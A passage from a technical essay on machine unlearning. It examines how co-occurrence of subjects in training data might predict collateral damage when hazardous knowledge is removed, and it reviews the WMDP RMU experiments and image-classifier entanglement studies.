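So a developer who removed virology by deleting *z*₁ could test the network on molecular biology questions that don't involve viruses and find no collateral damage. All the damage would be in the overlap between the two fields, where it is hardest to say what the developer wanted to keep.

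This is an illustration, not evidence about language models, and the damage that researchers have measured when unlearning virology is a separate matter.

### One document in a thousand

Suppose instead that 0.1% of documents require virology alone, as a history of quarantine might, and that the share requiring neither capability falls to 89.9%. Every combination of the two capabilities now appears in the data, so the exact theory predicts modular units.

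The reversal is large. In the new documents, *s*₂ − *s*₁ is −1, so the mixed unit needs a bias of 1 to keep its activation from going negative. That bias keeps the unit active in almost every document and raises its mean squared activation from 0.08 to 1.239, about ten times the combined 0.121 of the two modular units.

By contrast, reducing the share of documents that call on both subjects from 2% to 0.2% in the original table would not have changed the forecast. In the exact theory, frequency matters very little unless it is zero.

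A network with ReLU units can also leave the bias at zero. ReLU then turns the −1 into 0, and in the exceptions the network wrongly indicates that molecular biology is present. This adds a squared error of 1 in 0.1% of documents, or 0.001 on average, but the network still uses 0.02 less activity than with the modular code. If training treats one unit of squared error as equal to μ units of activity, this code has a lower total loss than the modular one whenever μ is below 20.

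That 20 is the number of documents that use both subjects for each one that uses virology alone. This is the ratio to estimate, because frequency does matter when the network is allowed some errors. The calculation compares only two codes and leaves out weights, but it agrees with the simulation in which Dorrell and colleagues lowered the penalty on errors and the network stopped encoding a rare corner accurately.

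Nobody knows the value of μ for a language model, but there is some reason to think that rare documents affect what a model learns. *DETER* (2026), which describes a way to suppress a capability during training, cites a finding by Shilov and colleagues that a model's loss on a filtered subject falls quickly when even a few documents get past the filter.

### Subjects that never meet

Two subjects may also never appear in the same document. Suppose that a share *p* of documents calls on virology, a share *q* calls on heraldry, and no document calls on both. The covariance is −*pq*. For a unit that adds the two variables, the left side of the inequality is (*p* + *q*)² − 2*pq*, which simplifies to *p*² + *q*², the same as the right side. The two sides are also equal for other positive weights, so the tie between Latin and law in the earlier example did not depend on the particular numbers used.

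The weight penalty breaks the tie because it is lowest when the two variables' weight patterns are at right angles. Two patterns made only of positive weights can't be at right angles if they share a unit. A negative weight would make that possible, but it would require a bias. An efficient network with enough units should therefore represent virology and heraldry in separate units.

All this holds only when both subjects are rare. Suppose instead that 60% of documents use one capability, 30% use another, and none use both. The network now needs less activity to represent the absence of the common capability than its presence, since it is absent from only 40% of documents. The second capability never occurs without that absence, which is the same pattern as in the virology example. Separate units have an average total activity of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, while a mixed code has 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. Specialist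 subjects appear in far fewer than half the documents in any general collection of text, so the tie is the relevant case for them.

### Estimating the table from a real corpus

Replacing the invented shares with real ones means dividing a corpus into pieces, deciding which capabilities each piece requires, and counting the combinations. How each step is done can change the forecast.

The pieces of text have no standard size. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) joins 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of Wikipedia text into one sample and records which of 10,000 common words appear anywhere in it. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) deletes everything except nouns, then counts pairs up to 16 places apart in the same article, giving closer pairs more weight. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol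 Grounding in Language Models* (2025) counts within training chunks of 512 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. These studies count words, but anyone counting capabilities must also choose a size.

Counting whole documents will make mixing of the virology kind look more likely than counting short passages will. An article might have one paragraph on how an outbreak spread and another on the proteins of the virus. The whole article calls on both virology and molecular biology, but its first paragraph calls on virology alone. Joining passages can therefore empty the table's virology-alone corner, but it can never fill a single-subject corner that was empty before. It can also put two subjects together that never share a passage.

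Co-occurrence can be counted within short passages, because a language model's activations change with every token, or within long ones, because the model can also use everything earlier in the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tries to keep medical capabilities out of a model while preserving biology, suggests that models can learn capabilities from short stretches within documents. The safest course is to count at several passage lengths and distrust any forecast that depends on the length.

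Labeling which passages require virology is harder, because a topic classifier detects what a passage is about, and a passage about viruses may not require any virology to predict. A more direct method would be to train two models, one with virology text and one without, and compare their losses on each passage. That would take a lot of compute, so most people would probably settle for topic labels.

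*DETER* shows how fine-grained topic labels can be. A simple classifier scores every token using the activations of two small language models, one of which reads the text backwards. The classifier learned from labels that the researchers derived from the internal features of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. A token had to activate three medical features to count as medical. Using such labels to predict entanglement is awkwardly circular, because they come from how one network has already divided up the subject, and the aim is to predict how a network will divide it.

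Even good labels are too noisy to measure rare combinations of capabilities reliably. In *DETER*, the document classifier would leave 15% of medical documents in the corpus at the threshold that best balances misses against false alarms. In the original table, 2% of documents call on both virology and molecular biology, and none call on virology alone. If a molecular biology classifier also missed 15%, it would wrongly label 0.3% of all documents as virology alone, three times the share that reversed the forecast. Someone would have to read the apparent exceptions to check them. A classifier that has learned to associate viruses with molecular biology may also hide real exceptions by labeling them as molecular biology.

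Searching only the virology documents makes exceptions easier to find. If 0.1% of all documents require virology alone, that is about one in 21 virology documents, and a random sample of 62 would contain at least one with 95% probability. Ruling out exceptions as rare as one in a million of all documents would take around 60,000 virology documents, all correctly labelled.

Documents can also differ in how much they need a capability. If every virology document needs molecular biology at only half strength, the best mixed unit subtracts half of *s*₁, and the saving falls from 0.02 to 0.005. With graded variables, how much of the corner is missing depends on how much molecular biology the least demanding virology document needs, so a single virology document that needs none fills the corner.

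### Whether a capability is a source variable

Even with a perfect table, the problem remains that a capability is not a source variable. The theorem is about quantities the network has to output, and no language model has to output whether a document requires knowledge of virology.

Interpretability researchers have the same trouble with source variables, which they usually call features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They prefer the last but admit that it is slightly circular. Using it to forecast which properties get their own units would be completely circular, because it defines features as the properties that get them.

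The variables a network needs may also come from the task rather than from co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the relative position of two American cities, such as whether one is north-west of the other. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so there was no pattern of co-occurrence to learn, but the network still learned something close to a map. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when the researchers kept only the directions in its activations that encode coordinates, and to 22.4% when they removed only those directions.

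Counting city pairs would not have revealed that latitude and longitude were the source variables, and counting virology documents may miss variables in the same way.

### Units in a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which carry a long list of numbers, the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its results back to it. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no preferred axes. If all its numbers were rotated together and the surrounding weights adjusted to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether a single number in the stream is modular, because the answer would depend on an arbitrary choice of rotation.

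The theorem can therefore apply only where something makes individual units special. In transformers, this happens in the MLP layers, where each unit passes its total through a nonlinear function. The theorem also requires that activations are never negative, which ReLU guarantees. But many transformers use GELU, a smooth variant whose output can fall to about −0.17, and many others use gated units, which multiply two numbers and can have strongly negative outputs.

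If activations can be negative, each unit can centre its activation on zero. The corners then no longer matter, and modular units have no advantage over mixed ones. GELU is probably close enough to ReLU for some of the theory to still apply. Gated units are a more serious problem. In the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues, removing whole units could not separate two tasks, and the same may be true of gated networks.

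The training penalties differ as well. Language model training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but no explicit penalty on activity. In the theorem, it is the activity penalty that favors modular units. If a transformer does keep its activity low, the cause must be indirect.

### More variables than units

The theorem assumes that a network has more units than source variables, which is almost certainly false for a language model, at least if the variables include everything from Python syntax to heraldry. A network with too few units has to rely on superposition, which changes the predictions about which capabilities share units.

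Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in a very small model. The input is a list of features, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list **x** into a shorter list **h** = **Wx**, then approximates **x** as ReLU(**W**ᵀ**h** + **b**). The loss is the squared error, with more weight on more important features. Each column of **W** is the direction in which the network stores one feature. If two directions aren't at right angles, activating one feature slightly activates the other, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

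When a network has five features to represent in two dimensions, the number it stores depends on how rare the features are. When features are common, it stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the others. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five in a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions with little error because they seldom occur together, and ReLU removes the interference whenever it is negative.

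Units also become more mixed as features become rarer. In a version with ten independent features and five ReLU units, every unit was dedicated to one feature when features were active at least half the time, and every unit was mixed when they were active 5% to 8% of the time. Every combination of the features' extreme values was present, so joint range doesn't explain the mixing. By this measure, a subject that appears in 2% of documents is a strong candidate for sharing units. Elhage and colleagues caution that this version of the model gets no benefit from its hidden ReLU and that training will lead it to bypass the ReLU where possible.

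They then made some features depend on each other. The network placed correlated features, which were always active at the same time, at right angles if there was room. With less room, it placed them side by side, and with even less, it merged them and stored only their sum. It placed features that were never active together in opposite directions.

The first result agrees with Dorrell and colleagues' theory. The correlated features were active together, but their strengths varied independently, so one could be near its maximum while the other was near zero. Their joint range was almost a full square, and an efficient network with enough units would also represent them separately.

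The theories make different predictions about features that never occur together, such as virology and heraldry. In the theorem, mixing the two takes the same activity as keeping them separate, and the weight penalty then separates them. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes a simple case in which two features share one dimension, one as positive values and the other as negative. The network can't represent both at once, but this loses nothing if they never occur together. In a network with more features than dimensions, virology and heraldry are therefore ideal for sharing a dimension.

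Virology and molecular biology have a correlation of 0.43 in the original table. Elhage and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a network with enough room will store them at right angles, whereas the theorem predicts that it will mix them. In a crowded network, both approaches predict some overlap, but with opposite signs. The theorem's mixed code has a unit whose activity rises with molecular biology and falls with virology. Elhage and colleagues' results suggest that the two features will lie side by side, so that both push activity in the same direction.

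Deleting *z*₁ in the mixed code harms molecular biology only in documents that involve viruses. If the two subjects instead have separate directions 60 degrees apart, erasing the virology direction weakens the signal for molecular biology by a quarter in every document. A developer could look for this difference by testing molecular biology questions that involve viruses separately from those that don't.

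### Evidence from real text

Elhage and colleagues used artificial features with simple dependencies. Prieto and colleagues put real word statistics into the same small model and found that interference between correlated features can be useful. The word "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so a network that stores them in similar directions can use one to help restore the other. Exploiting correlations this way also requires smaller weights. A network that stores *d* words separately and filters out the interference needs squared weights that add up to about *d*, while one that exploits the correlations can use a total of *m*, its number of dimensions.

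Related words clustered when the network had only 200 dimensions for 10,000 words. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. A penalty on weights evidently pushes related variables together in a crowded network, whereas in the theorem it pushes variables apart. The crowded network seems the better model of a transformer.

The word "Beatles" is a strong example of this dependence. The network could hardly restore the word when given it alone, but it did much better with real passages, and the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of those containing "Beatles". The network recognised the band mostly from those surrounding words. If a language model stored some of its virology this way, removing the neighbouring molecular biology would also remove that virology, though Prieto and colleagues did not test removal.

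Larger models show traces of the same statistics. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observed in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. They proved that a simple word-embedding model, which learns only co-occurrence, will therefore arrange the months in a circle. The predicted shape closely matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model.

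They also deleted every sentence in which two months appear together, and the months still formed a circle at moderate embedding sizes. The use of many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, varies with the seasons, and their co-occurrence with each month is enough to determine its position on the circle.

Deleting those sentences removed all sentence-level co-occurrence between months, but the arrangement of the months hardly changed. This counts against forecasts made from a table of only two subjects. A table for virology and molecular biology leaves out cells, vaccines, evolution and everything else that connects them. The experiment concerns the directions of words, not units or damage, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. But it does suggest that removing one co-occurrence count can have little effect when thousands of other relationships remain.

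*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) observes that most of this theory comes from simple models. It also finds that in real language models, co-occurrence correlates strongly with the average effect of attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine words. Co-occurrence may matter more early in training than late. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* tracked how models learn to connect words in child-directed speech with tokens that describe the surroundings. At first, models best connected the words that appeared most often with the matching description, but later improvements no longer followed co-occurrence counts.

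## What unlearning hazardous biology damaged in the WMDP experiments

The virology example in the previous section was arithmetic on invented documents. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) reports a similar test on working language models. Researchers removed hazardous biology, then tested what the models still knew about viruses and about biology in general. The models kept most of their college biology but lost much or all of their virology. The texts the researchers used could have caused this loss even in a model with no shared units, so it is not conclusive evidence of entanglement.

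### The questions and the papers

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a public set of four-choice questions that test for knowledge useful in making weapons. The first release had 4,157 questions. The revised version has 3,668, of which 1,273 are about biology, 1,987 about cybersecurity and 408 about chemistry. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

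Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the experts asked about knowledge that leads up to weapon-building, is closely related to it or forms one part of it. In biology, this includes the history of biological weapons, research on germs that could cause pandemics, and laboratory work with viruses. Li and colleagues want models to keep general biology but list expert-level virology among the things to remove, so some loss of virology was intended.

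The WMDP experiments measured unintended losses with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with 57 subjects, including virology and college biology. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes MMLU's virology questions as introductory and says that a model that can no longer answer them has unlearned too much.

The biology forget set consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, that the experts drew on to write the questions. Li and colleagues also built a retain set from PubMed papers across general biology. They left out every paper in the forget set and used keywords to exclude papers on the topics of the questions.

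The final experiments used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of this retain set. The unlearning method worked better when the forget and retain sets were very different. The WMDP paper attributes this to the risk that similar papers would reteach the model the unlearned material.

### How CUT and RMU work

The method interferes with the activations that pass from one layer of the model to the next. For each token *t*, let *M*(*t*) be the list of activations at one chosen layer, and let *M*₀(*t*) be the same list in an untouched copy of the model. Before training, the program draws a random direction **u** of length one and keeps it fixed. The two losses are

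forget loss = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over tokens in the forget set,

retain loss = average of ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖² over tokens in the retain set,

and training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss.

The forget loss pulls the activations for every token of a hazardous paper towards the same distant point, *c***u**. The retain loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. For Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues set *c* to 6.5 and α to 1,200, and used the activations at layer 7. Training changed only the MLP weights in that layer and the two before it.

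The WMDP unlearning method was originally called CUT, and it pushed activations in a direction meant to make the model respond like a novice. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and the effect came from making the activations larger. The method was therefore changed to use a random direction and renamed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A copy of the project's code notes on Ecosyste.ms dates the change to 23 April 2024.

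*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) analyses why RMU makes a model fail on hazardous text. If unlearning works well, every token of a hazardous passage reaches the later layers as nearly the same list of numbers. Those layers then have little information about the passage, and the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers with low confidence. The target's length, *c*, also has to be large enough relative to the activations. With *c* at 6.5, RMU worked in layers 3 to 10 of Zephyr-7B, where the activations for hazardous text start out shorter than 6.5, but did little in later layers, where they are longer. The paper therefore proposes Adaptive RMU, which sets *c* to a multiple of the activations' original length.

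A simplified calculation shows how strictly a weight of 1,200 protects the retain set. Suppose that any change that moves the activations for hazardous text a distance *d* towards the target also moves those for retained text by a small fraction ε of *d*. If the hazardous activations start near zero, the total loss is (*c* − *d*)² + αε²*d*², which is smallest when

*d* = *c* / (1 + αε²).

The hazardous activations move 89% of the way to the target with a leak of 1%, about half of the way with a leak of 3%, and less than 8% of the way with a leak of 10%. The method therefore has little effect unless the network separates the two kinds of text very well.

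Wikipedia articles are easy to tell apart from research papers on viruses. An exam question about viruses belongs to neither set, so the training protects the model's ability to answer it only to the extent that the question resembles Wikipedia.

### Virology fell to chance

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after RMU in the revised version of the paper. Guessing would score about 25%.

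| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
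| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| All of MMLU | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The first version of the paper, which used CUT, shows the same pattern. In Zephyr-7B, college biology fell from 65.3% to 64.6% and virology from 52.4% to 22.9%. In Yi-34B, college biology fell from 88.2% to 81.9% and virology from 56.6% to 27.7%. The same original models have slightly different starting scores in the two versions, presumably because the researchers changed how they ran the tests.

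These tests are small, with 144 questions in college biology and 166 in virology. After RMU, Zephyr-7B correctly answered seven fewer questions in college biology and 44 fewer in virology. The drop of seven is too small to interpret with much confidence, but the drop of 44 is a severe loss, equal to more than a quarter of the virology test.

This collapse barely shows in the average MMLU score, because MMLU has 57 subjects and a loss of 26.5 points in one of them lowers the average by less than half a point. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its summary of *The WMDP Benchmark* that CUT left accuracy on MMLU "nearly untouched", which is true of the test as a whole.

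In virology, Zephyr-7B lost 97% of its original lead over random guessing, compared with 84% on the hazardous biology questions and 11% in college biology. Yi-34B lost all of its lead in virology and 89% on the hazardous questions. Only Mixtral-8x7B lost a larger share on the hazardous questions (82%) than in virology (63%).

So in two of the three models, the side effect was more complete than the intended effect. This may be partly because some of the hazardous questions, such as those on history, need little knowledge of viruses.

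Dang and colleagues' analysis suggests that a question sets off the large activations if it resembles the forget set closely enough, leaving the model able only to guess, and that the model answers other questions as it did before. On this reading of the percentages, nearly all virology questions set off the disruption in Zephyr-7B, but only about one in nine college biology questions did. Those might be the ones that involve viruses, which researchers could check by looking at individual answers.

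### Computer security as a parallel case

Li and colleagues unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge at the same time, and the losses followed the same pattern. Zephyr-7B's score fell 20 points on computer security, the nearest MMLU subject, and one point on college computer science.

But accuracy on computer security didn't fall to chance. Its margin over random guessing shrank by 50% in Zephyr-7B, 64% in Yi-34B and 40% in Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller share than virology lost in each model.

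The difference may come from how the researchers built the two forget sets. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for passages on offensive techniques, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10, and kept only those that scored at least 9. They told the model to give low ratings to text that discusses security without enough detail to carry out an attack. They did not filter the biology forget set this way. It contained research papers, which presumably include a lot of ordinary background.

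If ordinary material in a forget set causes damage, we would expect more damage in virology than in computer security, and this happened in all three models. But the comparison covers only two subjects, which differ in many other ways.

Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they weren't sure the benefits would outweigh the harm to the models' general abilities. Chemistry scores hardly changed after RMU, so the method does not simply disrupt answers to every question about dangerous science.

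### Other methods on the same model

Li and colleagues also tried three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent. SCRUB trains a copy of the model so that its outputs differ from the original's on the forget set but match them on the retain set. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

The table shows how many percentage points the model lost under each method and its score afterwards on MT-Bench, a conversation test on which the original model scored 7.33.

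| Method | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | All of MMLU | MT-Bench afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 4.2 | 15.0 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 1.00 |
| SCRUB | 19.9 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 6.9 | 1.43 |
| SSD | 13.5 | 14.4 | 21.6 | 17.4 | 5.48 |
| RMU | 32.5 | 26.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 7.10 |

The large gap between virology and college biology appears only with RMU. LLMU lowered scores by about the same amount in both subjects, while SCRUB and SSD lowered them more in college biology. All four methods started from the same model, so the two subjects shared the same units before unlearning in every case. Those shared units therefore can't explain on their own which subject's scores fall more.

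The comparison would be more convincing if the older methods had worked better. LLMU and SCRUB left the model barely able to hold a conversation, and a model in that state will do badly in most subjects. In an extreme example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model answered a question about a fictitious author's parents by repeating the word "always" after unlearning with gradient ascent.

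SSD is more interesting because it acts directly on parameters and left the model fairly fluent. It lowered scores in college biology more than in virology or on the hazardous questions. One would expect this if hazardous and general biology rely on many of the same parameters and Wikipedia text relies on them less. But SSD also lowered the college computer science score by 15 points. Li and colleagues adapted it from a method for image classifiers, so it may have done this damage simply because it was too imprecise for this task.

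### What might have caused the loss of virology

The loss of introductory virology has at least three possible explanations. Introductory virology may share units with hazardous biology, Wikitext may have contained nothing that protected it, or the forget set may already contain so much ordinary virology that the method removed it directly. These explanations predict different results if researchers change the texts.

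| Explanation | If the forget set contained no ordinary virology | If the retain set included introductory virology |
|---|---|---|
| Shared units | Virology would still suffer | Virology would suffer, or hazardous knowledge would survive |
| No protection in the retain set | Virology might still suffer, because nothing protects it | Virology would survive while hazardous knowledge disappeared |
| Ordinary virology in the forget set | Virology would mostly survive | The two sets would conflict, and forgetting would weaken |

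Li and colleagues favour the explanation based on the retain set. They write that RMU can't precisely separate what to unlearn from what to keep when the retain set is Wikitext.

That must be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why college biology survived. Wikitext contains no research papers on general biology either. Yet when Li and colleagues ran RMU on Yi-34B, the activations for their unused biology retain set stayed roughly the same, while those for the forget set grew enormously. Leaving text out of the retain data seems to do serious harm only if the text also resembles the forget set.

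Another experiment by Dang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used Adaptive RMU, again with Wikitext as the retain set, to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B. At layer 7, accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects fell from 58.9% to 39.4%. When they removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity at the same layer, accuracy on MMLU as a whole fell only from 58.1% to 55.0%. Both runs used the same retain set, so the difference must come from what they removed.

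The forget loss counts every token in a paper from the biology forget set equally. Because nobody marked which sentences were hazardous, it acts as strongly on a sentence that any virology textbook might contain as on one that describes something dangerous. This is probably the main cause of the lost virology knowledge, although confirming it would require measuring how much ordinary virology the papers contain.

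The explanation based on shared units is harder to assess because nobody examined the units, and RMU is poorly suited to testing it. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reports that removing a single direction from an RMU model's activations restores much of its hazardous knowledge, which suggests that RMU mostly adds noise to the model when a hazardous subject comes up. Li and colleagues also suspect that RMU hides knowledge more than it removes it. When they retrained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, its score on the hazardous questions recovered.

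If RMU works mainly by adding noise in certain contexts, a unit used for both virology and college biology could stay intact and fail only on text about viruses. College biology scores could then survive even if the two subjects shared most of their units, and virology scores could fall to chance even if the subjects shared none. The six models that Wybitul and colleagues trained are better suited to showing the effect of shared units.

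### A retain set closer to the subject

Dang and colleagues tested whether a better retain set would eliminate the damage. They used Adaptive RMU on Zephyr-7B and replaced Wikitext with the biology and cybersecurity retain sets that Li and colleagues had built but not used.

Without Wikitext, the unlearning method mostly failed. At 26 of the 29 layers tried, the score on hazardous biology stayed within two points of the original 63.7%. It fell substantially only at layers 6, 8 and 10, where MMLU also fell to 30.1%, 38.3% and 29.3%. With Wikitext at layer 7, the same method reduced the hazardous biology score to 23.7% and kept MMLU at 55.0%.

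Dang and colleagues blame the similarity of the forget and retain sets. They sampled 1,000 documents from each and measured the share of words, and of pairs of neighbouring words, in a retain document that also appear in a forget document. The average overlap was 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs in biology, and 27.5% and 12.3% in cybersecurity.

These figures are weak evidence for that explanation. Any two English documents share words such as "the" and "of", and Dang and colleagues give no overlap figure for Wikitext as a comparison. The results for the two subjects also fit it poorly. The cybersecurity sets overlap more, yet at layer 7 accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity fell from 43.5% to 33.3% with almost no loss on MMLU, while accuracy on hazardous biology hardly changed.

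Similarity in the model's activations is a more plausible obstacle than shared words. By the earlier calculation, a leak of only 10% from the forget papers to the retain papers would stop the method almost completely. This could explain why the method failed even though activations for general biology papers stayed roughly normal in Yi-34B. A leak of a few percent might be too small to notice when those papers are only being observed, but it would matter a great deal once they are in the retain set, where any change in their activations is weighted by 1,200.

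If so, the network processes the two kinds of paper in similar ways, which is a form of entanglement. But Dang and colleagues kept the settings they had used with Wikitext, and a smaller weight on the retain loss might have given a better compromise. The calculation also doesn't explain why the model collapsed at three particular layers.

The experiment also couldn't show whether a better retain set would preserve knowledge of introductory virology. Li and colleagues had used keywords to keep the topics of the hazardous questions out of the biology retain set. Many of those topics concern viruses, so the set probably contains little virology of any kind. Dang and colleagues report MMLU only as a whole, so their results can't show whether Adaptive RMU narrows the gap between virology and college biology.

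### What the training data would have predicted

A forecast from co-occurrence would have ranked the losses correctly, with virology suffering most and college biology much less. Text about dangerous viruses nearly always requires introductory virology, which usually requires some general biology, while most general biology involves no viruses. But anyone who had skimmed the forget set would have guessed the same ranking without counting anything in the training data.

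In the worked example's mixed code, deleting the unit for the narrower subject harmed the broader subject only in documents that required both. If hazardous biology were the narrower subject and introductory virology the broader one, the models should still have been able to answer most introductory virology questions. Instead, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B lost almost all of the knowledge they needed to answer them. RMU doesn't delete units, so this doesn't refute the theory, but the damage spread much further than the sharing in the mixed code would explain.

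## Experiments that vary the overlap between what is forgotten and what is kept

The WMDP experiments compared subjects that differ in many ways besides their overlap with the hazardous material. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of overlap more directly by varying it in experiments on image classifiers. They built forget sets with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method they tried did worse on the high set than on the low one. But much of the difference came from how much each set required the network to forget, and less from damage to what was kept.

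### A score for entanglement

The entanglement score uses the network's embeddings. An image's embedding is the list of activations it produces just before the final layer, which picks the class. Let φᵢ be the embedding of image *i*. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of the retain set *R*, μₛ the average for the forget set *S*, and μ the average for all the training images. The score is

ES = (average of ‖φᵢ − μᵣ‖² over *R* + average of ‖φᵢ − μₛ‖² over *S*) / ½(‖μᵣ − μ‖² + ‖μₛ − μ‖²).

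The numerator adds up how widely each set is scattered around its own average. The denominator measures how far the two averages are from the overall average, and therefore from each other. The score is high when both sets are widely scattered and their averages nearly coincide.

The score isn't directly connected to units, because rotating the embeddings leaves every distance unchanged. A modular code and a mixed code can therefore have exactly the same score. The score also depends more on averages than on overlap. If the forgotten images formed a ring around the kept ones, the two averages would coincide and the score would be infinite, even though the sets didn't overlap.

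### Three forget sets

Zhao and colleagues trained a network on all the images, then ranked the images by how far their embeddings were from the average embedding. The 3,000 farthest images became the low-entanglement forget set. For the other two sets, they moved down the ranking until the entanglement score had risen enough. The three sets' scores were 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

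Maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of data, provides a check on the score. If the score is right, this distance should fall from the low to the high set. It fell by almost half on CIFAR-10 but changed by less than 0.1% on CIFAR-100.

They used two common network designs, ResNet and VGG, and a third dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The unlearning methods fall into a few families:

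- Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set alone, in the hope that the forget set fades. L1-sparse does the same with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero.
- NegGrad is gradient ascent, NegGrad+ is a weighted form of gradient difference, and SCRUB is the copying method from the WMDP comparison.
- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would differ if the forgotten images had never been in the data.
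- Random-label trains the network to give wrong answers on the forget set. SalUn does this too, but changes only the parameters that matter most for that set.

The standard of success is a network retrained from scratch without the forget set. The "tug-of-war" score compares the unlearned network with the retrained one:

ToW = (1 − *d*(forget)) × (1 − *d*(retain)) × (1 − *d*(test)),

where each *d* is the difference in accuracy between the two networks, ignoring its sign, on the forget set, the retain set or new test images. A perfect match scores 1. The table shows the scores for low, medium and high entanglement, using ResNet-18 on both datasets.

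| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.944 → 0.928 → 0.759 | 0.920 → 0.626 → 0.377 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.952 → 0.923 → 0.908 | 0.919 → 0.770 → 0.765 |
| L1-sparse | 0.945 → 0.926 → 0.836 | 0.920 → 0.884 → 0.866 |
| NegGrad | 0.929 → 0.887 → 0.766 | 0.895 → 0.616 → 0.476 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.941 → 0.920 → 0.800 | 0.921 → 0.914 → 0.854 |
| SCRUB | 0.944 → 0.939 → 0.920 | not reported |
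| Influence unlearning | 0.928 → 0.890 → 0.744 | 0.892 → 0.595 → 0.442 |
| SalUn | 0.783 → 0.656 → 0.618 | 0.920 → 0.613 → 0.579 |
| Random-label | 0.767 → 0.663 → 0.443 | not reported |

### Harder to forget or more damage

The main weakness of the design is that changing the split changes what must be forgotten as well as how entangled it is. The first row of the table shows this problem, because the score also falls for a network that has not unlearned anything and so can't have suffered collateral damage.

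The accuracy of a network retrained without the forget set shows how much forgetting each set requires. The retrained network correctly classified 95.1%, 94.1% and 77.3% of the three sets, from low to high, on CIFAR-10, and 92.2%, 62.8% and 37.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. The original network classified nearly all of them correctly. To match the retrained network on Tiny-ImageNet, a method has to lower accuracy by about eight points on the low set and 62 on the high set. The larger change could do more damage even if the high set shared no more of the network with the kept data than the low set does.

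Collateral damage is easier to see in the accuracy on the retain set alone, shown here as a percentage for the same networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.7 → 98.7 → 98.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 100.0 |
| L1-sparse | 100.0 → 100.0 → 95.2 | 100.0 → 98.0 → 99.3 |
| NegGrad | 99.9 → 96.5 → 97.9 | 98.9 → 90.9 → 80.4 |
| NegGrad+ | 100.0 → 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 → 100.0 |
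| SCRUB | 100.0 → 100.0 → 99.9 | not reported |
| Influence unlearning | 100.0 → 99.4 → 98.2 | 99.6 → 86.6 → 86.9 |
| SalUn | 91.4 → 96.2 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 86.8 → 82.4 |
| Random-label | 95.4 → 92.2 → 91.9 | not reported |

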